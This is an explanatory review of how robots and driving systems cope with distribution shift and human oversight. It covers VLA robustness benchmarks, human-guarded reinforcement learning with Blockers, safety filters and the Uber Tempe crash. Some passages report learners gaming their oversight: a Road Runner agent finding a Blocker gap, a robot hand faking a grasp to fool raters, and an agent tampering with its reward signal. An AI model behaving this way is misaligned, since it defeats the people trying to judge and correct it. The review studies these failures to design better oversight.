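Environment shift comes from changes in the world between training and use, such as new objects, rooms, lighting, camera positions, people or hardware. Policy-induced shift comes from the policy's own errors and can occur even in the room where people recorded the demonstrations. When a robot fails somewhere new, it is often hard to tell which shift caused the failure.

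### A failure in a new kitchen

Suppose a robot loads cups into a dishwasher reliably in the laboratory but fails in a new kitchen. Video shows the gripper closing slightly too early, tipping a cup over and then fumbling beside it. The kitchen's different cups or lighting may have caused the error. But the robot may occasionally tip cups over in the laboratory too, and the demonstrations may include no cups lying on their sides.

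To find out, we can vary the kitchen and the robot's situation separately. In each place, a person steers the robot through the task and stops at, say, 50 points along the way. At each point the policy takes control for a few seconds, and an observer notes whether it completes the next small step. The policy's own errors can't have produced these situations, since a person steered the robot into them. The experimenter then repeats the test from situations that follow a typical mistake, such as a cup on its side. The success rates below are invented:

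| Starting situation | Laboratory | New kitchen, result A | New kitchen, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the person's path | 98% | 98% | 70% |
| After a typical mistake | 40% | 40% | 30% |

Under result A, the kitchen makes no difference. The robot fails there for the same reason it sometimes fails in the laboratory, and it needs corrections in the states that follow its mistakes. Under result B, the kitchen itself causes the policy's first mistake, so the robot needs data from more kitchens. Comparing the policy's commands with a person's on recordings from the new kitchen would take less work, but *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that the difference between the two often doesn't correlate with performance on a real robot.

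The two shifts can also amplify each other. Suppose the policy makes a mistake it can't recover from on 0.1% of steps in the laboratory and on 0.5% in the new kitchen. Over 200 steps, its success rate falls from 82% to 37%. The kitchen causes the extra mistakes, and each one makes the attempt fail because the policy can't recover. This inability to recover also lies behind the εT² bound. The tests described next run the policy from start to finish in changed surroundings, so their results combine both effects.

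### Tests that change one thing at a time

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its standard test uses the same tasks, objects and instructions as its training demonstrations, and the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the test at a time and ran each task 50 times. They tested OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, three vision-language-action models trained on LIBERO. The table gives the range of average success rates across LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

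| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard test) | 93–99% | 82–98% | 93–98% |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 81–98% | 79–95% | 92–98% |
| Wording of the instruction | 96–98% | 82–97% | 93–97% |
| Background and other surroundings | 0–98% | 27–60% | 46–73% |
| Position of objects | 0% | About 0% | 8–38% |
| The task itself | 0% | 0% | 0–1% |

The models coped with new wording because they made little use of the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before. When they removed the bottle it was meant to pick up, the arm reached for the empty spot and tried to grasp. The scene was probably enough to predict the movement in training, so the policy didn't need the instruction, much as de Haan and colleagues' driving network didn't need the road when it could use a brake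 light.

When objects were moved, π0.5 almost always succeeded on some tasks and rarely on others, a pattern its average success rates obscure. In one group of ten tasks, it succeeded 98% and 90% of the time on two tasks and at most 12% of the time on each of the others. These results reflect LIBERO's demonstrations as much as the networks, because when the bowl is always in nearly the same place, a policy can imitate the demonstrations without learning to locate it.

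In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a larger simulated test with 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change. They trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller action-chunking network with no pretraining, on 100 undisturbed demonstrations of each task. Visual changes cut ACT's success rate by about 29% on average and π0.5's by 8% to 10%. Randomising the starting positions hurt both policies, especially in two-arm tasks, where success fell by 41% for ACT and 51% for π0.5. However, a small drop doesn't necessarily mean a policy is useful. With nothing changed, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of single-arm runs and 13% of two-arm runs, compared with 29% and 45% for ACT.

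ACT's success rate barely changed when the instruction changed, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that the model ignored the instruction. On two-arm tasks, paraphrasing the instruction reduced π0.5's successes by 64%, and replacing it with random words reduced them by 91%. Rewording had hardly affected the same pretrained model in LIBERO-PRO. Sensitivity to language therefore seems to depend heavily on the fine-tuning method and demonstrations.

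Morgan and colleagues also repeated five tasks on a real arm with ACT. Success rates in the simulator accounted for only about half of the variation in success rates on the real arm. The simulator was better at predicting how much each change would reduce success relative to the undisturbed task, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points.

Robustness has improved unevenly. *DIVA* (2026) describes LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks that differ in seven respects. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that camera changes lowered success on LIBERO-Plus from over 90% to below 30%. A newer model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two percentage points to changes in lighting, background or sensor noise. It lost 21.3 points when the layout of the objects changed and 78.8 points when the camera moved, which left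 its success rate at 9.8%. Moving the camera is especially disruptive because it changes which movement is needed to reach each position in the picture.

### What more demonstrations buy

The obvious remedy is to record demonstrations in more places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* measures how much this helps, using over 40,000 demonstrations collected with hand-held grippers and more than 15,000 tests on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its mat. The central experiment paired each training environment with a different object, then tested the policies in eight new environments with two new objects in each.

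Testers gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − score = β · Nᵅ

where N is the number of environment–object pairs, and β and the negative exponent α are fitted to the results. With 32 pairs, the score for placing the mouse was 0.933. The fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. Going by these two points, each doubling of the number of pairs removes roughly 30% of the remaining shortfall. At 50 demonstrations per pair, 1,191 pairs would mean almost 60,000 demonstrations for one simple task. The prediction also goes 37 times beyond the data and assumes that the shortfall can shrink all the way to zero.

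Extra demonstrations stopped helping after about 50 per environment-object pair. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total. Someone with time for 1,600 demonstrations would therefore do better to record 50 in each of 32 places than 200 in each of eight. With 16 environments, recording several objects in each brought almost no further gain.

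Following this recipe, the researchers reached average success rates of 85% to 92.5% on four tasks in new environments. Success varied widely between environments. For pouring water, the average was 85%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 percentage points across the eight environments. The recipe also relied on a vision network pretrained on other images. Training that network from scratch cut the score for pouring water from 0.90 to 0.03.

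*π0.5* (2025) extends the question to whole homes. Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, with the same number of distinct training samples for each, and tested them in mock homes absent from the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, packed items into a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed. Progress on these tasks generally increased with the number of training locations.

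The model trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes themselves, so unfamiliar surroundings can explain little of its remaining failures. But performance was much worse when the researchers left out the data from other robots and from the web, even for a model trained in the test homes. In three real homes, the robots did about as well as in the mock ones, although unfamiliar drawer handles remained a problem.

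Physical Intelligence tested a successor model, π0.7, in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Across 14 sequences of three to six instructions, it followed instructions much better than π0.5 and π0.6. It also transferred shirt folding to a heavy two-armed robot for which the company had collected no laundry data, with an 80% success rate. Ten experienced teleoperators who had never folded shirts with that robot succeeded 80.6% of the time.

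A new task was harder than a new room or a new arm. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, π0.7 completed only part of the job. Physical Intelligence reports that it did much better when a person told it what to do step by step. The company then trained a higher-level policy on these instructions, after which the robot could do the task without the person. The human input consisted only of words, so nobody had to steer the arm.

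*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results. Local evaluators chose the tasks at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. The study tested five vision-language-action models, including π0.5, and three general-purpose AI models. Without task-specific training, none succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

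In a separate part of the study, each of the five robot models received 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site on the same robot. π0.5 succeeded 84% of the time with a single Franka arm and 93.6% with a two-armed robot, but no model completed any task on a humanoid. The two parts of the study used different tasks, so the local demonstrations may account for only some of the difference.

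These results are compatible with π0.5's success in new homes. Physical Intelligence changed the home but tested only a few kinds of housework that the training was meant to cover, while RoboColosseum changed the place and the task together. The models in RoboColosseum also had different training data.

Local data seem to help in driving too. The company Wayve reported that after 500 hours of additional American data, its model's performance on American roads approached its performance in Britain (James, 2025, *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*).

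### When the helper leaves

Human help during training also creates a mismatch with deployment. If a person takes over at the first sign of trouble, such as a slipping grip, the data include the rescue but not what happens when the robot continues alone. Once deployed without a helper, the robot does continue past that point, and it may reach states that are missing from its training data.

The mismatch can also distort what a system learns from its data. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that if a grasp starts to slip and a person completes the lift, crediting the whole run with success can reinforce the bad grasp. It cites TORL-VLA, a method whose critic does not credit the robot's actions before a takeover with the success that follows.

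Safety records have the same gap. VentureBeat reported that Waymo's cars had 18 accidents in 6.1 million autonomous miles in Phoenix up to September 2020, with a person behind the wheel for almost all of those miles. In 29 other cases, an accident would probably have happened if the driver had not taken over. Counting only actual accidents would have missed 29 of the 47 actual or probable accidents, or 62%. Developers can estimate the missing ones by simulating what the car would have done without the driver's intervention, but the estimate depends on the simulation's accuracy.

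A policy trained with a helper can work alone, as Goecks and colleagues' drone landings showed. But they tested the policy on the same simulated task they used for training, so their results don't show what happens when the helper leaves and the surroundings also change.

Systems can also fail just after a takeover. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model supervised a robot policy and stepped in when it seemed to be failing. In one set of runs, the system recovered from only 11 of 35 failed attempts after an intervention, while 22 remained unfinished and two were unclear. In the main evaluation, the robot failed 11 tasks under supervision that it had completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. Sometimes the corrective grasp missed, and in other runs the policy couldn't find its target when it regained control. A human supervisor might hand back control more skilfully, but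 *ROVE* cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at takeover caused sudden jumps and worse behaviour afterwards.

Researchers often measure progress by how rarely people intervene. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects failures and calls for help, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of training, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, but ARMADA started from a higher rate and so had further to fall. A robot can also achieve a low rate by avoiding its task, like the lander in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that never goes near the ground.

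A more direct test is to run the same policy with and without a helper. Where failures are harmless, the helper can press a button at the moment they would have taken over and let the robot continue. These runs show how many takeovers were necessary and record the states that a takeover would have kept out of the data. Unassisted practice, which *π*0.6* combines with corrections, supplies some of the same data.

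### Corrections from deployment

Corrections collected during deployment can reduce both kinds of shift, because they come from the places where the policy has to work and from the mistakes it makes there. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts, with self-reported figures, by two partner companies that collect such corrections commercially.

Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area, and remote staff intervene when a fold goes wrong. Weave compared two versions of π0.6 fine-tuned for folding, one of which was also pretrained on Weave's data. Per load, the extra data reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%. Weave doesn't state how many loads it counted, or whether the gain carries over to a laundromat that contributed no data.

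Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and Ultra uses people's interventions as training data for the next version. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that percentage is a share of working time, as Weave's autonomy figures are, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Both companies measured robots with people on call to help, so their figures don't show how the robots would perform without help.

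In driving, developers have to sort takeovers before training on them, because drivers also take over when the car has done nothing wrong. *DRARL* (2025) looks for a reason in the policy's behaviour behind each robotaxi takeover. If it finds one, it trains the policy in imagined situations built around that reason, since a given problem may appear only once in the logs. If it finds none, it leaves the policy unchanged. *TakeAD* (2025) uses takeovers twice, first as actions to imitate and then as evidence of what the expert prefers.

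Ren and colleagues' work on production cars in China showed the value of moving corrections earlier. Their method also limits where the corrections apply. They train a scorer to rate paths, using expert driving and signals of good and bad driving from the takeover logs. For the moments before a takeover, an alternative path replaces the original training target only if it scores higher. The targets for normal driving stay the same. This should keep the model from losing good driving behavior while it learns from a minority of bad moments. The cars don't have to run the scorer, because it only prepares the training data.

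*Zetta ζ* (2026) uses experience from failures without retraining the policy. It adds routines that recognise particular failures and recover from them. On one LIBERO-PRO task, routines developed on other tasks raised successes from 9 out of 20 to 20 out of 20.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

All these remedies take time, so a robot also needs to detect when it is in a situation it can't handle and stop or ask for help. Many detectors measure how far an observation is from the training data or, like HG-DAgger, how much several networks disagree. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses such estimates to decide when a surgical robot should hand control to a person. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines several detectors for different kinds of failure and trains them without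 examples of failure. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method, asks for help when a state is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, and sets its thresholds according to how many interventions people can provide.

A stricter threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms, so no single error rate describes a detector. Error rates from robots in everyday use are hard to find. HG-DAgger's threshold separated riskier rollouts from safer ones in simulation, but that result doesn't show what share of collisions the threshold would have caught.

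Even a very low false-alarm rate per check can cause many needless interruptions. Suppose a detector checks the robot once a second during a five-minute task and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of checks, independently each time. It will interrupt 26% of the runs that would have succeeded. If 10% of runs would fail and the detector catches 90% of those, only about 28% of the interrupted runs would have failed. A supervisor who gets mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

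How unfamiliar a situation looks is also not a reliable sign of whether the model will fail. Changing the lighting barely affected the newer model tested on LIBERO-Plus, but a detector that compares images might well raise an alarm. In LIBERO-PRO, moving familiar objects to new positions cut the success rate of two of the three models to almost zero. A detector that checks only whether it recognises the objects would miss this change, and a supervisor would get little warning from an arm that reaches for a missing bottle without hesitating.

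## Dangerous actions and situations nobody foresaw

A robot learning to stack plastic cups can drop a hundred of them, but a car must not hit a pedestrian even once during training. Reinforcement learning alone can't meet this standard, because the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it.

### The case for a human guard

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Trial without Error* (2017) that a person has to watch the learner and block its worst actions before they happen. They call an action catastrophic if the overseer would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Driving too slowly, by contrast, is a fault that training can correct later.

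An agent usually needs more than one accident to learn to avoid it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained agents to collect apples on a simulated platform without walls. Even in the best case, an agent using ordinary reinforcement learning fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to.

The learner can also forget to avoid a danger. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues declared part of the screen off limits and set the penalty for entering it higher than anything the learner could gain in a game, but the learner still went back occasionally. In a related test, a learner that was still training attempted a forbidden move about 12 times per 1,000 games. The rate fell to 3 per 1,000 when the researchers froze its parameters, and to zero when it also stopped choosing its actions at random. Further training seems to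 cause the forgetting, because a learner that avoids a danger sees few new examples of it.

Starting from demonstrations is safer, but a policy cloned from them can deviate at any step, and later reinforcement learning can reintroduce dangerous actions.

The argument for a guard assumes that a person can recognise the danger, that they will do so in time, and that a safe action is still available. Some researchers state the first assumption openly. In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige limit their method to environments where people understand the dangers, and Rahtz and colleagues assume that a person can tell when a run is heading for trouble.

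### Blocking dangerous moves in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea on three Atari games, defining one catastrophe in each. In Pong it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level, which the player avoids mostly by staying away from the pursuing coyote. A player can avoid all three at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

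Training went as follows:

1. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched an untrained learner play a slowed-down version of the game.
2. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it. A safe action took its place, and the learner received a penalty.
3. The system stored each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person had blocked it. A neural network, the "Blocker", then learned to predict these labels.
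4. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

The researchers also had to choose how dangerous an action must look before the Blocker stops it. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but blocks many harmless actions. They suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it until the learner can make progress.

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human overseer and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also prevented every catastrophe when used with other learners, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

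In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that still means about 1,000 deaths in ten million frames.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed almost completely. By dying at the right moment, a player can repeat part of the first level and score more points there than on the harder second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't block the learner there. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

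The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They had collected no new labels, so human labelling errors had apparently caused much of the problem.

A learner will repeat any kind of death that brings points and that the Blocker lets through, just as it exploits the errors of a reward model. It can find such gaps without intending to deceive. A Blocker therefore has to be reliable on actions the learner will discover later, and its accuracy on stored examples doesn't guarantee that. Pong was easier because a paddle near the bottom of the screen looks much the same every time.

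### How long the guard has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time from three quantities. Let t be the time a person needs to judge one observation, and N the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. If one observation in every ρ is catastrophic, the person has to judge ρ × N observations to collect them, so the total time is

C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

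Examples of a learner's mistakes take longer to collect when the learner is already safer. The learner in that experiment was a beginner that often tried the forbidden move. Once it had learned to avoid the move, ρ rose to about 100,000. With a learner this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. In eight-hour shifts, that is more than 330 working days for a very simple danger.

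Dangers that appear late in training also increase the time a person must spend supervising. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly ledges in many rooms, the learning agents of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every ledge, which researchers estimate would take a person at least a year to watch.

Later methods reduced the time a person spends overseeing by changing the data that the person sees. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019), the learner first built a model that predicts the result of each action, then planned with it. A person oversaw only the first 25 episodes, at most 1,000 steps in total, which would take about 13 minutes at 0.8 seconds a step. The table shows how many catastrophes occurred during training in two small grid worlds, where the learner had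 to avoid fire or water.

| Training method | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 162 | 188 |
| Reinforcement learning with a Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning first, no Blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Planning first, with a Blocker | 7 | 22 |

On held-out data from the water task, the Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planner's behaviour caught every dangerous action. But 22 catastrophes still occurred while the learner was training, probably because it later reached situations that the held-out data didn't cover.

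Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, present MBHI, a method that reduces both t and ρ. In their simulated tasks, the only dangers were touching an obstacle or crossing a boundary, so each label took about 0.1 seconds. They also hid the penalty for crashing, so that the learner kept crashing, and sometimes started it next to an obstacle. Oversight then took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged walker. These measures work well in a simulator, but with a real car they would mean staging near-accidents.

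None of these shortcuts helps with a danger that first appears after the person has left. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says the person must either watch the whole time or return when the system detects something new. Returning only when needed depends on recognising unfamiliar situations, which current detectors do imperfectly.

### When the last moment is too late

Blocking an action prevents an accident only if a safe action remains. In Pong, for example, a player about to lose a point often cannot reach the ball, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues excluded dangers of this kind from their experiments and expected their method to be less useful against them.

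Xu and colleagues tested this with two versions of a task in which a puck must reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck's top speed is the same in both, but it can brake from full speed in one step in the first version and needs about 13 in the second. A Blocker that judged only the next step prevented crashes in the first version but not in the second. Before each action, MBHI runs the policy forward in a learned model and checks the predicted states for danger. If it finds any, a planner takes over and steers the puck away early.

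MBHI almost eliminated crashes in both versions of the puck task. Looking further ahead than necessary made little difference to safety, but not looking far enough ahead would miss the danger. Choosing how far to look ahead therefore requires knowing roughly how early a mistake can become irreversible.

A more general approach calculates which states are already doomed. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use the equation

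V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where ℓ(s) is a safety margin that is negative if a failure has occurred in state s, and s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it always takes the safest action from now on. For example, if a car is 20 metres from a wall but needs 25 metres to stop, ℓ is still positive but V is already negative. The safety filter lets the ordinary policy act while V is positive and switches to the safest available action when V reaches zero.

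In one test, a robot arm lifted an open bag of sweets. If the arm pulls up the bottom of the bag too quickly, a spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets have fallen out. People only had to label images that showed a visible failure, which is much easier than recognising the danger in advance. A learned model of the robot's surroundings, called a world model, then identified the earlier states that led to those failures. In experiments, adding a safety filter based on this model to an imitation-trained policy reduced safety failures by 63.6%. However, the world model needed varied training data, including examples of unsafe behaviour.

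### Near-accidents are missing from demonstrations

Good drivers notice trouble early and avoid it, so recordings of their driving contain few near-accidents. A human guard's corrections can fill this gap only after the learner gets into danger.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes this problem at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. The researchers had 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days of continuous driving, with no real collisions. A policy trained only to imitate these examples would get stuck behind parked cars or hit them. The researchers explained that the policy may never have seen near-collisions in training (quoted in The Register, 2018).

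The researchers therefore created the missing mistakes artificially. ChauffeurNet's input is a map-like view from above rather than camera images, with other road users shown as boxes, so moving the car in the picture is easy. The researchers took a recorded stretch of driving and, at its midpoint, shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the shifted point that brought the car back to its original destination. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road.

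Imitating such paths would teach the car to crash, so training also penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users or off-road areas. In half of the training examples, chosen at random, the policy learned only from these penalties. Altered examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones, to keep the policy from learning to swerve.

In simulation, the researchers tested each version in 20 variations of several situations. The full version hit a parked car in 10% of runs, compared with about half for the others. Some variations may have left too little time for any driver to avoid the parked car. When the car started off-centre on a curve, the policy trained only by imitation never recovered. Adding altered paths let it recover in half of the runs, and the full version always recovered. However, the full version was too aggressive when overtaking a slow car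 and grazed the edge of the road in two runs.

On recordings of ordinary driving, the imitation-only policy predicted the expert's path more accurately than the full version, even though it drove much worse. Accidents are so rare in the recordings that they hardly affect the average error.

Like ALVINN's shifted pictures, ChauffeurNet's artificial mistakes cover only the errors its designers thought of. The training examples show the car drifting or turned the wrong way, but not another driver reacting unexpectedly to its swerve. The final version could drive a real car, but Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software and could still drive too aggressively in rare situations.

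### Staying alert

A person who knows what to look for can still miss it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often leaves people to watch for rare failures, a task they do badly. Citing earlier vigilance research, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

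People also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading, and the slowest response took more than 25 seconds. People react faster when a situation is urgent, but even Sirius's operator, who was watching the robot arm the whole time, needed about two seconds.

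On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, with a single operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | Looks down towards the centre console, where a phone is streaming a television show |
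| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and doesn't predict that she will cross the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second and gives no warning | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still not braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
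| 0.02 | – | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision entirely, not to reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid radar interference. The design relied on the operator to intervene, but the alert came far too late for an operator who wasn't already watching.

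The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that usually works. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and inadequate state oversight. Uber recorded its operators on video but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had gone from two safety drivers per car to one less than five months before the crash.

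People at Uber had foreseen this kind of situation. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered people crossing roads away from crosswalks, and operator training covered such crossings. But the software did not allow for them, and the only protection was one operator's attention.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

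The Tempe operator was supervising a system under development, not correcting a policy as it learned, but staying alert is also hard during training, and gets harder as the learner improves. In Pong, with one forbidden move per 166 observations (ρ = 166) and 0.8 seconds per observation, the overseer saw a forbidden move about every two minutes. At ρ = 100,000, the wait would be about 22 hours, far longer than the half hour Bainbridge gives as the limit of sustained attention.

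A lapse by the overseer during training can also have a lasting effect, because the Blocker learns to allow any dangerous action the overseer missed. But an untrained learner makes enough mistakes to keep the overseer busy. Researchers can also slow down a game or pause a robot arm, which they can't do with a car in traffic.

Giving people full control doesn't remove human error either. Rahtz and colleagues asked contractors to explore the apple platform without falling off, but some fell off. They described the work as extremely monotonous, and contractors reported mild motion sickness during one round of feedback.

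### When a failure looks like a success

An attentive person with plenty of time can still misjudge what they see. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reported that the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. People couldn't judge the distance from that angle, and their approval trained the policy to produce the illusion. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

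More judges would not have solved this, because people who see the same misleading view will probably all make the same mistake. A majority vote of three people reduces a 10% individual error rate to 2.8% when their mistakes are independent. A person guarding the robot through that camera would also have had no reason to intervene.

A learner can also corrupt the reward signal. In another version of the apple task, the distance between two blocks determined the ordinary reinforcement learner's reward. Instead of collecting apples, the learner pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. People could easily see this and mark it as unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that people can't recognise.

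### Slower review, more views and simulation

Slowing an agent down gives people more time to judge its actions. Frye and Feige's agent pauses in unfamiliar surroundings, suggests two actions and asks a person to choose. The person can answer "neither" if both are too dangerous. In their experiments, the probability of pausing was 0.5ᶠ, where f is how many times the agent had already asked in the same surroundings. It therefore always asked the first time, but after five requests the probability was only 3%. Its surroundings were just the four neighbouring squares of a grid, so a new danger two squares away wouldn't make it pause. The experiments used a program in place of a person, so they don't show how well real people would judge. Pausing is practical for a software agent about to send an email, but not for a car travelling at 45 mph.

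People can also judge an action better after seeing its consequences. In Frye and Feige's method, the person sees longer and longer clips as the agent learns, because an action that looks poor by itself may lead to a good result a few steps later. Longer clips should also reveal delayed harm, but unless the clips come from a simulation, the agent will already have caused that harm.

A second camera would probably have shown the false grasp. But some dangers can't be seen from any angle, such as the shifted weight inside Agia and colleagues' recycling bin. Checking more views also takes longer, and doubling the time per judgement doubles the human time in Saunders and colleagues' formula.

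In a simulator, researchers can repeat rare situations as often as they like. Bansal and colleagues thought that thoroughly exploring difficult cases in simulation would be the key to improving their driving policy. However, a simulator written by hand contains only the dangers its designers included. Saunders and colleagues add that accurately simulating people isn't feasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

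Learned world models avoid the need to write a simulator by hand. The method that Rahtz and colleagues tested, called ReQueST, was introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). In the apple task, it worked like this:

1. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform while trying to stay safe. A network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action.
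2. The network generated imaginary runs, including falls. A person watched them and drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was, which trained a reward model.
3. The system searched for imaginary runs that the reward model rated especially high or low, and the person judged these too. This can expose behaviour that the model overrates before the agent tries it. The person's judgements took ten hours in total.
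4. The agent used both models to plan its actions in the actual game.

Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of those falls were the contractors' own. After training, the agent rarely fell but usually collected only two of the three apples, whereas the ordinary learner collected all three. The agent remained about as safe when the researchers repeated the process without any recordings that contained a fall, apparently because the remaining recordings showed enough of the area near the edge.

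Some situations become dangerous all at once. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so recordings of the robot being operated carefully don't show what happens when the cup falls. Practising with plastic cups might help if the model can apply what it learns to porcelain.

A world model can also make wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model whose training data didn't show the robot entering a dangerous area. When the model simulated the robot going there, its prediction showed the robot suddenly jumping to a safe place. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would allow the dangerous action, and a person reviewing the predicted run would see nothing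 wrong.

The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and makes the filter more cautious when they differ. This should help when errors appear before the danger, but not when the first error appears in the accident itself.

More caution makes the robot less useful. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter adjusted to let very few failures through may also block safe actions. Suppose the model's internal description of a scene doesn't record whether a cup is full. Tilting the cup causes a spill only if it's full, but the filter can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to block both or allow both. A stricter threshold won't help unless the robot can also sense whether the cup is full.

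## What human involvement costs, and ways to need less of it

Studies usually report human effort as a number of demonstrations or as the share of steps under human control. Both measures leave out much of what a developer pays for. Besides the operator's wages, the developer pays for the robot, which loses value whether or not anyone is using it. Many recordings are discarded, and other people check and label the rest. Supervisors have to stay attentive while nothing goes wrong, and those who oversee several robots lose time switching between them.

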